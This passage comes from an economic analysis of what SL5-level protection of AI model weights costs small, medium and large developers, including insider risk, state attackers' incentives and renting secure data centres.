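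Applying OpenAI's share to the medium and large developers gives final runs of $192 million and $1.92 billion. Security then costs 130% of the final run for the medium developer and 83% for the large one. For the small developer, it costs 504% with Z.ai's share or 274% with MiniMax's. The percentage still falls as developers grow, but the gap between the small and medium developers narrows if smaller companies put more of their computing into final runs. With MiniMax's share for the small developer, the elasticity between the small and medium developers rises from 0.3 to about 0.5.

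Comparing security costs with spending on the final run alone is misleading, however, because the security measures also protect the experiments. Counting lost speed only on the final runs would lower the figures for the medium and large developers to 83% and 36%.

A wider measure would include the computing that serves customers, since the same team and rules protect it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing about equally between customers and research in 2025. This calculation assumes that the medium and large developers do the same, and that serving customers adds one site for the medium developer and four for the large one. It also assumes that the small developer spends about 5% as much on serving customers as on research, as Z.ai did. Security then costs the small, medium and large developers 59%, 10% and 7% of what they spend on all computing. This measure helps the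 medium developer most, because its team of 100 also protects the computing that customers pay for.

### As budgets grow

The cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). For the medium developer, the team of 100 and the single site cost $110 million, or 5.5% of training spend. If that cost stayed fixed while training spend doubled every year, it would fall to 0.7% of training spend after three years. If training spend grew by a factor of 3.5 every year, it would fall to 0.13%.

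Anthropic has grown faster than that. Tom's Hardware estimates that it spent at least $1.2 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025 and at least $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026, a fivefold rise. If yearly spending is double those amounts, the $110 million falls from 4.6% of it to 0.9%. Anthropic has also signed up for computing that Tom's Hardware estimates will cost about $103 billion a year once delivered. If two-thirds of that went to training and research, as in early 2026, the $110 million would be 0.16% of that share, and a 5% slowdown would cost $3.4 billion a year.

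A company of that size would need more than 100 specialists and more than one site, so its total security cost per dollar of training spend would not fall this fast. Costs treated as fixed, such as software proofs and specialists' pay, may also rise over time, and their share of training spend falls only if training budgets grow faster than these costs.

Cheaper training, by contrast, raises security cost per dollar of training spend. Sytsma (2026) observes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once one developer has demonstrated a capability, others can usually reproduce it at falling cost. Suppose a model that takes $2 billion of computing to develop today takes half as much each following year. Three years later, a developer with a budget of $250 million could have an equally capable model, and the same $110 million in security costs would be 44% of its training spend. If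 dangerous models still needed SL5 by then, more of the developers holding them would be small and least able to afford it.

### More people and sites to attack

The model may underestimate security costs for large developers, because they have more employees an attacker could recruit, more buildings to enter and more software to break. RAND points out that even comprehensive security fails if a less secure copy of the weights exists elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues require every facility on the SL5 network to meet the full SL5 standard, so a large developer can't save money by giving minor offices on that network weaker protection.

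Suppose each employee has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of giving an attacker a way in. The chance that at least one does is 2% at the medium developer and 7.7% at the large one. To match the medium developer's 2%, the large developer has to cut the risk per employee to a quarter. If each halving of that risk costs another $20,000 per employee a year, the two halvings cost $320 million a year and raise the large developer's security cost from 8% to 9.6% of training spend.

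That is a real cost, but it is much less than the $900 million a year needed to erase the large developer's advantage over the medium one. With that money, the large developer could hire 1,500 more security specialists, bringing its team to 1,900, or almost a quarter of all staff. Protecting the weights alone probably wouldn't require so many, since RAND's limits on access don't grow with headcount.

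Research ideas could cost much more to protect, because a large developer has more of them, spread among more people. If the restrictions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe take twice as much time from the large developer's researchers as from the medium developer's, the outcome could be close to the one in the last row of the table of cases.

### Stronger attacks on better models

A state has more reason to attack a better model. In Sytsma's framework, actors weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. Spending $1 billion to steal a model from a developer with a $200 million training budget makes little sense if the state could build something similar for less. Spending the same amount to steal one from a developer with a $20 billion training budget could be worthwhile.

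If so, the small developer may not need SL5. SL3 would cost it about $18 million a year, assuming RAND's minimum of 24 security staff, $20,000 per employee, no special site and no slowdown. That is 9% of its training spend, close to the share the large developer pays for SL5. A survey of actual spending might therefore show security taking a similar share of the budget at every size, even though equal protection would cost the small developer far more per dollar of training spend.

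But training budgets are an imperfect sign of how much a state would value the weights. A state may lack the chips or engineers to build a model however much it spends, or may want one immediately. A small developer with an unusually efficient method could hold weights worth a top-priority operation to steal.

The comparison between the medium and large developers is more vulnerable to this objection. If the large developer had to spend a little over three times as much on its team and sites, its ratio would match the medium one's 12.5%. That seems quite possible if the attacker spends ten times as much. But SL5 by definition already covers attackers with up to $1 billion and 1,000 people, and the larger developer keeps its advantage if both developers face such an attacker. The objection holds only if the largest developers attract operations well above that ceiling, or if medium-sized ones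 rarely attract operations that reach it.

### Renting a secure site

Small developers can avoid much of the fixed cost by renting computing in a secure data centre that somebody else runs. The provider pays for the site and part of the security team once, then recovers the money from its tenants. A tenant's yearly security fee is

(1 + m) × K × T/X,

where K is the provider's yearly fixed security cost, m is its profit margin, T is the tenant's training spend and X is the training spend of all tenants together. The fee rises with T, so a cost that was fixed for the developer becomes one that grows with its computing.

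Suppose the provider takes over the $50 million site and 60 of the 100 security specialists, and those 60 cost $36 million, so K is $86 million. If the tenants spend $2 billion between them and the margin is 20%, the small developer pays a fee of about $10 million instead of $86 million. It still pays $24 million for the other 40 specialists, $4 million for vetting, monitoring and desks, and $10 million for lost speed. Its total drops from $124 million to $48 million, or 24% of training spend. Renting removes most of its disadvantage, but it still pays three times the large developer's share.

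The saving from renting depends on other tenants. If the data centre is half empty and the provider passes on the cost of the unused space, the fee doubles and the ratio rises to 29%. Renting stops saving money if the tenants together spend less than $240 million a year. A subsidised public site could charge less than K, which would protect small developers from that risk.

Renting computing is already normal for developers of every size. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax uses only cloud services for its research computing and that Z.ai relies mainly on outside providers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did not own significant amounts of computing in 2024, and Anthropic has contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and several others. Small developers lack a provider that sells SL5 space for training. Providers could use RAND's 2026 design for SL5 data centres as a template, but it covers running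 finished models rather than training them.

A large customer can fill a whole building and ask for shielding before construction starts, but it can also commit itself to a building that lacks the security it later needs. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic can leave most of its largest contracts only if the supplier defaults or fails to deliver. If such contracts don't include SL5 features, a developer would have to pay for conversion or rent secure capacity on top of what it already owes. Anthropic also uses four families of chips. If each family needed its own trusted software at $40 million a year, using four would cost the large developer $160 million a year, or 0.8% of its training spend.

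A tenant still has to vet its own researchers, give them secure desks and review the code they run on the weights, and it loses their time to the same delays. An attacker could also recruit the provider's staff, so tenants need chips that hide the weights from the provider as well as from outsiders. Those chips slow a tenant down by the same 5% as an owner.

Sharing a building also increases what an attacker can gain. If five developers keep their weights in one place, a successful operation might capture all five models. A state that would never spend $1 billion to steal one model might spend it to steal all five, so the provider may need full SL5 protection even if none of its tenants would have needed it alone.
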